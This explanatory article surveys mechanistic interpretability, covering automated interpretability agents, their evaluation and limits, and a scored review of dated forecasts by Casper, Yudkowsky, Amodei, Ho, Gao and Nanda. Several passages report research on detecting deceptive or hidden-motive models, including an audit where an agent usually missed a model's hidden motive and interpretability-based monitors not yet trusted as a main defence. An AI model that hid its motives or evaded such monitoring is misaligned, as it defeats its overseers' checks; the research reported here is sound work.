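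Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The agent therefore needed the real results, and memory alone can't explain its success. But its accuracy with fewer shuffled results could come from memory or from an ability to find the pattern in noisy data.

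The human answers can also be wrong, in which case an agent graded against them would lose marks for a correct finding. Earlier researchers had described one head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

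Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answer to compare against. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They used this to score how well each system had grouped the heads, from −1 to 1. For Wang and colleagues' circuit, random groups averaged −0.28, the agent's groups 0.03 and the human researchers' groups 0.21. The test can detect bad groupings, but it can't show whether the agent has described a group's job correctly.

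### How much labour automation saves

According to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, interpretability will soon have "scaling laws" that let researchers predict how much more interpretable a model will become with a given amount of compute. Choi and colleagues found something similar for neuron descriptions, where the best score rises predictably with the number of candidate descriptions. But the gains shrink quickly, the fitted curve approaches a ceiling, and the result covers only descriptions of single neurons.

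Even if descriptions took almost no time to write, the remaining work would limit how much faster the whole project could go. Suppose explaining a behaviour takes 100 hours of writing descriptions and 25 hours of combining them and testing the result. Fully automating the descriptions would cut the total from 125 hours to 25, so it could make the project at most five times faster.

The remaining work also grows faster than the number of neurons, because connections far outnumber neurons and the circuit that matters may change with the prompt. Producing labels for a million prompts with Patel and colleagues' method would cost at most about $600,000. A large company could easily afford that, but somebody would then have to decide which of the million graphs show anything important.

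Patel and colleagues tried to automate this choice as well. They labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. They examined the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, features related to rivers were active after "the highway begins to follow the North", although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had planned ahead. This is a promising way to find hypotheses, but two leads from 1,000 graphs explain very little of the model.

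The strongest reason for optimism is that agents may soon do the combining and testing too. Many of the failures Khan and colleagues saw were ordinary programming errors, such as lists of numbers with the wrong dimensions, which better models or tools could fix. Khan's and Haklay's teams both used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2, so their results may understate what agents can do now. Claude Code also produced untested explanations, and requiring an intervention before accepting one would prevent some of these.

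Arora and colleagues argue that even if researchers "solved" reverse-engineering and had a complete formal description of a model, they would still need language models to translate it into something a person could follow. The translation could introduce mistakes, and if the description had millions of parts, people could check only a small sample by hand.

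## Dated predictions and what became of them

Since 2023, researchers and companies have predicted how far interpretability will get by particular dates, and traders have bet on some of the same questions. Most of the deadlines fall between the end of 2026 and 2028, so only a few of these forecasts have a result yet. Some will never have one because nobody said what would count as success.

### Ten predictions about one paper

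On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do and gave each a probability. Casper thinks interpretability tools should have to beat other methods at practical tasks. The paper, which applied autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, came out later that month, and he scored his list the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024). The full list appears on the page of a later prediction market, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen…*

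| Predicted result | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the inputs that activate an entry make sense together | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Researchers turn selected entries up or down and watch the effect | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats standard methods | 20% | No | 0.04 |
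| A model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when its autoencoder is in place | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data included | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Fixing a bug that the autoencoder's training data did not include | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Detecting unusual inputs because the autoencoder reconstructs them badly | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to the autoencoder's entries | 10% | No | 0.01 |
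| Making arbitrary edits that nobody chose for being easy | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The last column is the first step in calculating a Brier score, the usual measure of how good a set of probabilities was:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Casper's squared errors add up to 0.2226, so his Brier score is about 0.022, which is excellent.

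Casper also scored the paper, adding $1-p$ points for each predicted result it delivered and subtracting $p$ points for each one it didn't, where $p$ is the probability he had given that result. The total was −0.74, because his ten probabilities add up to an expected 3.74 results and the paper delivered three.

He concluded that the paper had underperformed, and he began to worry that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. A shortfall of 0.74 is little support for that, because even if his probabilities were right and the ten results were independent, the number delivered would typically differ from the expected total by about one. He had a stronger complaint that Anthropic had not compared autoencoders with rival methods for editing or debugging a model, which would be a gap regardless of what anyone had predicted.

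Casper judged his own predictions, and some of the decisions were close. He accepted Anthropic's experiments with safety-relevant features as a demonstration of a useful type of task, but not as a fix for a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic hadn't shown that the method could compete with others. If he had also rejected them as a demonstration, his Brier score would have worsened from 0.022 to 0.082.

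In the later market, which allowed another year, traders bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. That required achieving five of the seven that Anthropic had missed. The price on Manifold implied a 16% chance in April 2025, and the market resolved NO on 2 June. The person running it presumed the answer was no and gave others a few days to argue otherwise, so the result doesn't show how many of the seven had been achieved.

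### Why a good score proves little

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. A low Brier score on ten predictions is weak evidence of calibration. If Casper's probabilities had been exactly right, his expected score would have been the average of $p(1-p)$, or 0.104. He did almost five times better than that, because every event turned out the way he thought more likely. If his probabilities were right and the events were independent, the chance of this was about one in four. He may have been a little lucky, or his probabilities may have been too close to 50%, but one paper is too little evidence to determine which.

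He gave a probability of 20% to only two results. If the true chance of each had been 40%, there would still have been a 36% chance that neither happened. Measuring how often a forecaster's 20% events occur, to within 5 percentage points, would require about 250 of them.

Predictions about a single paper also tend to succeed or fail together. If Anthropic had written about practical uses, it might have delivered several of the unlikely results at once. The other forecasts about interpretability are similarly linked, because they depend on the progress of the same few teams. There are only about a dozen of them, and most have no outcome yet.

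### A pattern unknown in 2006

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that locating a concept inside a model falls short of understanding the model, and he set up a market on Manifold, where people bet with play money called mana, to test a version of this view. In *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful…*, traders bet on whether anyone will have found a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky decides the answer by his own judgement. A holder of NO shares, evidently Yudkowsky, sold them all to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

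His example of what doesn't count is an experiment in which researchers edited the model GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model could also give directions to the tower's new location, but the researchers hadn't found out how. They had found only the bare fact, which the pioneers of AI could have written as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). Even that finding was weaker than it first appeared, because the edit seems to have drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it, as Nanda explained in his interview with Wiblin. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may answer "Rome".

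Yudkowsky also excludes map coordinates, nearest-neighbour methods, linear regression and several algorithms from neuroscience, because people knew about all of them by 2006.

Traders on Manifold have proposed various candidates. One asked about word vectors, which represent a word by its relations to other words, and scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with size and data. The idea behind word vectors is much older than 2006, and nobody discovered scaling laws by looking inside a model.

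Researchers found a better candidate by reverse-engineering simplified transformers trained on one mathematical problem. The networks had learned an optimisation method that adjusts to the amount of noise in the data, and the researchers called it new. But the networks were not language models, and the method is probably too similar to older statistical methods to count as new.

Another trader suggested binding vectors, which a model uses to track which attribute belongs to which person. Someone replied that older AI systems already did this with expressions like lives(Alice, Paris). Someone else asked whether extracting better causal models from a language model would count, and was told that a new notion of what it means to intervene on a cause would, but better models in a familiar format would not.

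One trader wanted to do research that would settle the market and asked for the simplest behaviour whose explanation would be enough. Yudkowsky answered, "Being able to talk like a person." That reasonably describes what he finds mysterious, but explaining it is far too large a task for one project. The trader had been studying small chess-playing networks but suspected they wouldn't count because people already knew how to build chess engines.

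The finding closest to what Yudkowsky has in mind nevertheless comes from chess. Lisa Schut and Been Kim extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions. According to Wiblin's summary, no human had discovered these concepts before. AlphaZero isn't a language model, so this finding can't settle the market either.

The main discoveries from 2024 to 2026 probably don't qualify under his rules. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it estimates the sum and works out the last digit separately, and both steps are familiar arithmetic. The fractal that Shai and colleagues found comes from updating probabilities on evidence, a centuries-old idea. The "global workspace" that Anthropic reported in Claude is named after a 1980s theory of consciousness.

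One trader noted a difficulty with the question: everything in a language model might turn out to consist of a dozen known parts, and then only their organisation could be new. The leading YES bettor argued on Manifold that if researchers came to understand completely how models do what older AI couldn't, and the market still resolved NO, then the idea of an unfamiliar pattern was probably incoherent.

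Yudkowsky described his intent as a somewhat different claim, which is easier to dispute: that by the end of 2026 people won't have any inkling of the thinking that lets language models outdo the AI of 2006. Researchers know that Claude Opus 4.6 can choose a rhyme before it writes the line, and they can change the rhyme by intervening, so they have at least an inkling of how it writes verse. This is evidence against the broader claim, but it doesn't support a YES resolution of the market, because planning ahead is an old idea. A NO resolution would therefore confirm only the market's narrower claim.

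The probability on Manifold fell from 34% in January 2025 to 20% that November. A copy of the page stored in May 2026 shows 26%, but it lists 789 traders, ten fewer than in November. The number of traders shouldn't go down, so the 26% is probably older than the 20%. If the market resolves NO, the squared error will be about 0.12 for the 34% forecast and 0.04 for the 20% forecast. If it resolves YES, the errors will be about 0.44 and 0.64. A single outcome can't show whether the traders were well calibrated.

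### Deadlines that companies set for themselves

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would try to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The plan included automated interpretability, and the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The problems remain unsolved, and the four years end in July 2027. The goal was only partly a forecast about interpretability, since OpenAI might have reached it by other means.

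In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems reliably in even very advanced models, within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035).

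A company can set a goal it expects to miss, so only the statement about the MRI is a prediction. The two dates are consistent if detecting most problems is much easier than building the MRI, but Amodei didn't explain the difference. He described the MRI as a check-up with a high chance of finding problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He didn't list the problems covered by the 2027 goal or say what failure rate would be acceptable. "By 2027" could also mean by the start of the year or by the end.

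Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, and he hoped it would gain a commercial advantage in industries where customers need explanations. But he also urged his competitors to invest in the field, warning that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready.

The evidence so far suggests that Anthropic will miss the 2027 goal on any ordinary reading of it. Amodei was encouraged by an exercise in which one group planted a flaw in a model and several teams found it, some with help from interpretability tools. But in Anthropic's 2026 audit of a model with a hidden motive, an AI agent with natural language autoencoders usually failed to find the motive when it couldn't see the training data. Anthropic's interpretability team also doesn't yet trust monitors built on such tools as the main defence.

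The boldest dated prediction came from Eric Ho, the founder of Goodfire, on a podcast. State of AI (2025) dates the episode to 8 July 2025 and summarises it as predicting "full decoding of neural nets by 2028". That phrase comes from one of the hosts, who introduced Ho in similar words. In Sequoia Capital's transcript, Ho's own answer is looser. Asked when people would confidently understand a network's features, circuits, patterns and weights, he replied that the answer might not look like that at all, because researchers might first need a new idea of what the units of computation are. He then said, "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out", and told the hosts to hold him to it.

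Ho's 2028 prediction seems hard to test because he didn't say which networks he meant or what someone would be able to do after figuring them out. Earlier in the interview, he had said that existing maps of networks were partial and the techniques flawed. One of the hosts joked that 2028 would be just in time for his next funding round. His company, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools and had taken money from Anthropic, in what Ho believed was Anthropic's first investment in another company.

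Ho may get some credit for saying that the units would have to change, because Goodfire's researchers now prefer neurons to the sparse autoencoder features he praised in that interview. But neurons are the oldest candidate.

### Bets on a model the size of GPT-2

In *leogao's Shortform*, Leo Gao of OpenAI announced a prediction market on whether researchers will fully interpret a GPT-2-level model by 2028. He works on this problem himself and wanted to see from the price whether people think it is a good research direction.

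A commenter asked what would happen if AI did the work, since nearly every path to YES they could imagine relied heavily on AI. Gao said he would count work done largely by AI assistants. If AI killed everyone first, he would cancel the bets or resolve the market NO. He would probably also cancel them if people solved alignment without interpretability and explained the model only after AI had transformed the world. Cancelled bets don't affect anyone's winnings, so the price is roughly the chance of success if neither of these happens first. Gao thought AI capable of a takeover by 2028 was extremely unlikely.

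In December 2025, Gao's field was still some way from the target. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he reported that his team could explain simple behaviours in weight-sparse models with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, and that a person could often understand such a circuit fully in a day. But neurons picked at random from the same models were generally much harder to interpret, and an interpretable GPT-1 was still a goal. A sympathetic commenter suggested calling a research agenda promising if it could lead somewhere in ten years, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. On that timescale, 2028 is very early. Hilton was still having difficulty with a network of 432 parameters in August 2026, which also suggests that 2028 is early.

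A second market, *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, was priced at 33% on Manifold in April 2026. Under its rules, it resolves YES when researchers broadly agree that GPT-2 is solved, and otherwise stays open until 2055, with no partial credit. So despite the title, the 33% is closer to the chance that researchers will ever agree on this than to the share of GPT-2 explained so far. One commenter pointed this out and suggested that the creator cancel the market or at least change the title.

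The rules are also inconsistent, since one passage defines "solved" as sufficient understanding of the majority of GPT-2's computations and another requires full understanding. Only eight people had traded, with 425 mana in total, so the three-point change from the price a year earlier, which was 36% according to Manifold, means almost nothing.

Another market, *Is superposition true?*, is vague despite a careful definition. Traders bet on whether the activations of a model like GPT are a compressed version of sparse, interpretable features that combine linearly. The creator will settle it by poll. Successful use of the assumption counts towards YES, and researchers abandoning the area counts towards NO. Both have happened to some extent. Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers discover things, and some teams have since turned to other methods. The price was 46% in December 2025, about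 what one would expect if traders couldn't guess how others would vote.

Two markets had more definite tests. In *Will OpenAI release weights to a model designed to be easily interpretable*, traders bet on whether OpenAI would share such a language model with an alignment organisation by the end of 2024. It resolved NO in January 2025. Later that year, OpenAI published research on weight-sparse transformers, which it designed to be easier to interpret. In *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via…*, traders are predicting the most that any one company will earn from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. They gave a 64% chance to at least $10 million. The market's creator will estimate the answer in January 2030. Revenue is measurable, but a company could earn that much from tools that explain only a small part of a model.

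None of these forecasts is about recovering grammar. The closest is a comment on Yudkowsky's market by a YES bettor, who expected interpretability to turn up something "new and strange about linguistics" along the way. Another Manifold trader also expected studying models to teach people about language, but only after 2026. Even a complete grammar extracted from a model might not settle Yudkowsky's market, because linguists had described agreement and filler-gap dependencies long before 2006. The grammar would have to contain a kind of rule they hadn't thought of.

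### How Neel Nanda changed his mind

Neel Nanda has rarely attached dates to his expectations, but he has described them often enough to show how they changed. In a February 2023 interview for AXRP, he said the field's core goal was to take a finished network and be really good at understanding what it does and why, even if this took a lot of time and effort. He called this an extremely high standard. He also thought it very plausible that researchers wouldn't get good enough at it to improve models, and said he was confused about how far findings from small models would carry over to much larger ones.

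He thought the field could be useful without succeeding completely. If a large team could spend two years searching one model for signs of misalignment, that would be reasonably useful. Doing it in a day would be better, and an automatic check that other researchers could run would be better still.

Later in 2023, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda agreed with Greenblatt and Shlegeris that the field wasn't yet useful for anything outside itself, though he hesitated to say it was very far from useful. He was already fairly pessimistic about listing all of a model's features to rule out deception, which he thought would require explaining something like 99.9%. He remained hopeful because models clearly had some structure, such as induction heads and neurons that respond to French.

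By July 2025, he had moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", in Wiblin's summary. He no longer expected that interpretability, or any other method, could guarantee that a model wasn't deceptive. He wanted to find deception "mediumly" reliably and to combine interpretability with other safeguards. He changed his mind partly because of experience. Sparse autoencoders for a single family of models, Gemma 2, had taken his team 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as training GPT-3, and simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests. One of his own papers had also needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and he wasn't entirely sure about the last of them.

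That December, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it was turning to pragmatic work. He didn't return to his earlier hopes even after Cammarata made the case for readable neurons in late 2026.

Nanda's position has changed less than the slogans suggest. He already had doubts in 2023, and he now works towards something close to the less ambitious end of his scale, a long and expensive search for signs of misalignment. He did give up hope of understanding a whole model well enough to be sure about it. That hope can't be scored as a prediction because he never gave it a probability.

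### What came early and what came late

The table compares the main forecasts. For those whose deadlines have not yet passed, the last column shows how far the work had progressed by December 2026.

| Forecast | Forecaster's stake | Test | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: solve the core problems of superalignment in four years | Its own research programme | None stated | Team dissolved in 2024; problems unsolved |
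| Casper, May 2024: ten possible results of one paper | Critic of the research | His own reading of the paper | Three happened, seven didn't; Brier score 0.022 |
| Yudkowsky's market: a pattern unfamiliar in 2006, by the end of 2026 | Known sceptic; judges the market | His own judgement | Due at the end of the month; no strong candidate |
| Amodei, April 2025: reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Runs Anthropic | None stated | Monitors in use, but not reliable enough to be the main defence |
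| Amodei, April 2025: an "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years | Runs Anthropic | A broad description | Too early to score |
| Ho, July 2025: "figure it all out" in 2028 | Sells interpretability tools | None stated | No way to score it |
| Gao's market: fully interpret a GPT-2-level model by 2028 | Works on the problem | Full interpretation | Far from done |
| GPT-2 market: researchers agree that GPT-2 is solved | Play money only | Consensus, with no real deadline | Not solved |

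Full understanding has come more slowly than its supporters hoped. Nobody has produced even an interpretable GPT-1. Practical uses of sparse autoencoders have also been slow to arrive. Casper gave competitive uses a chance of 25% or less, and he was right about the 2024 paper. DeepMind later found that sparse autoencoders mostly failed to beat simpler methods at the tasks it tried.

Tools for looking inside large models came faster. Amodei said in April 2025 that researchers could now trace a model's thoughts and identify millions of concepts in it, and that nobody could do either a year earlier. The leading YES bettor on Yudkowsky's market expected useful advances in automated interpretability during 2024 and 2025, and in 2024 Transluce published cheap descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. The same bettor thought models might represent most things as directions, the simplest way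 to do so. That has held up reasonably well, although researchers have also found features that need several dimensions.

Some practical successes came from tools that hardly anyone expected much from. In 2024, Casper gave only a 5% chance that the next paper would use an autoencoder to fix a bug it hadn't seen in training. Two years later, natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find the faulty training examples that made Claude answer English speakers in Russian. Casper's prediction concerned a different tool and a single paper, so this doesn't count against it. But it is a real case of debugging, and someone who judged the field only by its progress with sparse autoencoders would probably not have expected it so soon.

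The forecasters also failed to predict that researchers would return to studying neurons. Amodei wrote that the vast majority of neurons in language models were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, and Ho thought the field had mostly resolved superposition by unscrambling these mixtures. Within about 18 months, Ho's colleague Cammarata was arguing that most neurons had been readable all along. If Cammarata is even partly right, the experts were wrong about which parts to study as well as how long the work would take.

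Most of the forecasts that are too vague to score come from people who run companies. That may be because they talk to the public in slogans, or because breaking a precise promise would hurt them. Sceptics can be vague too. Yudkowsky's market has a date, hundreds of traders and a long description, but its outcome still depends on what one person finds unfamiliar.
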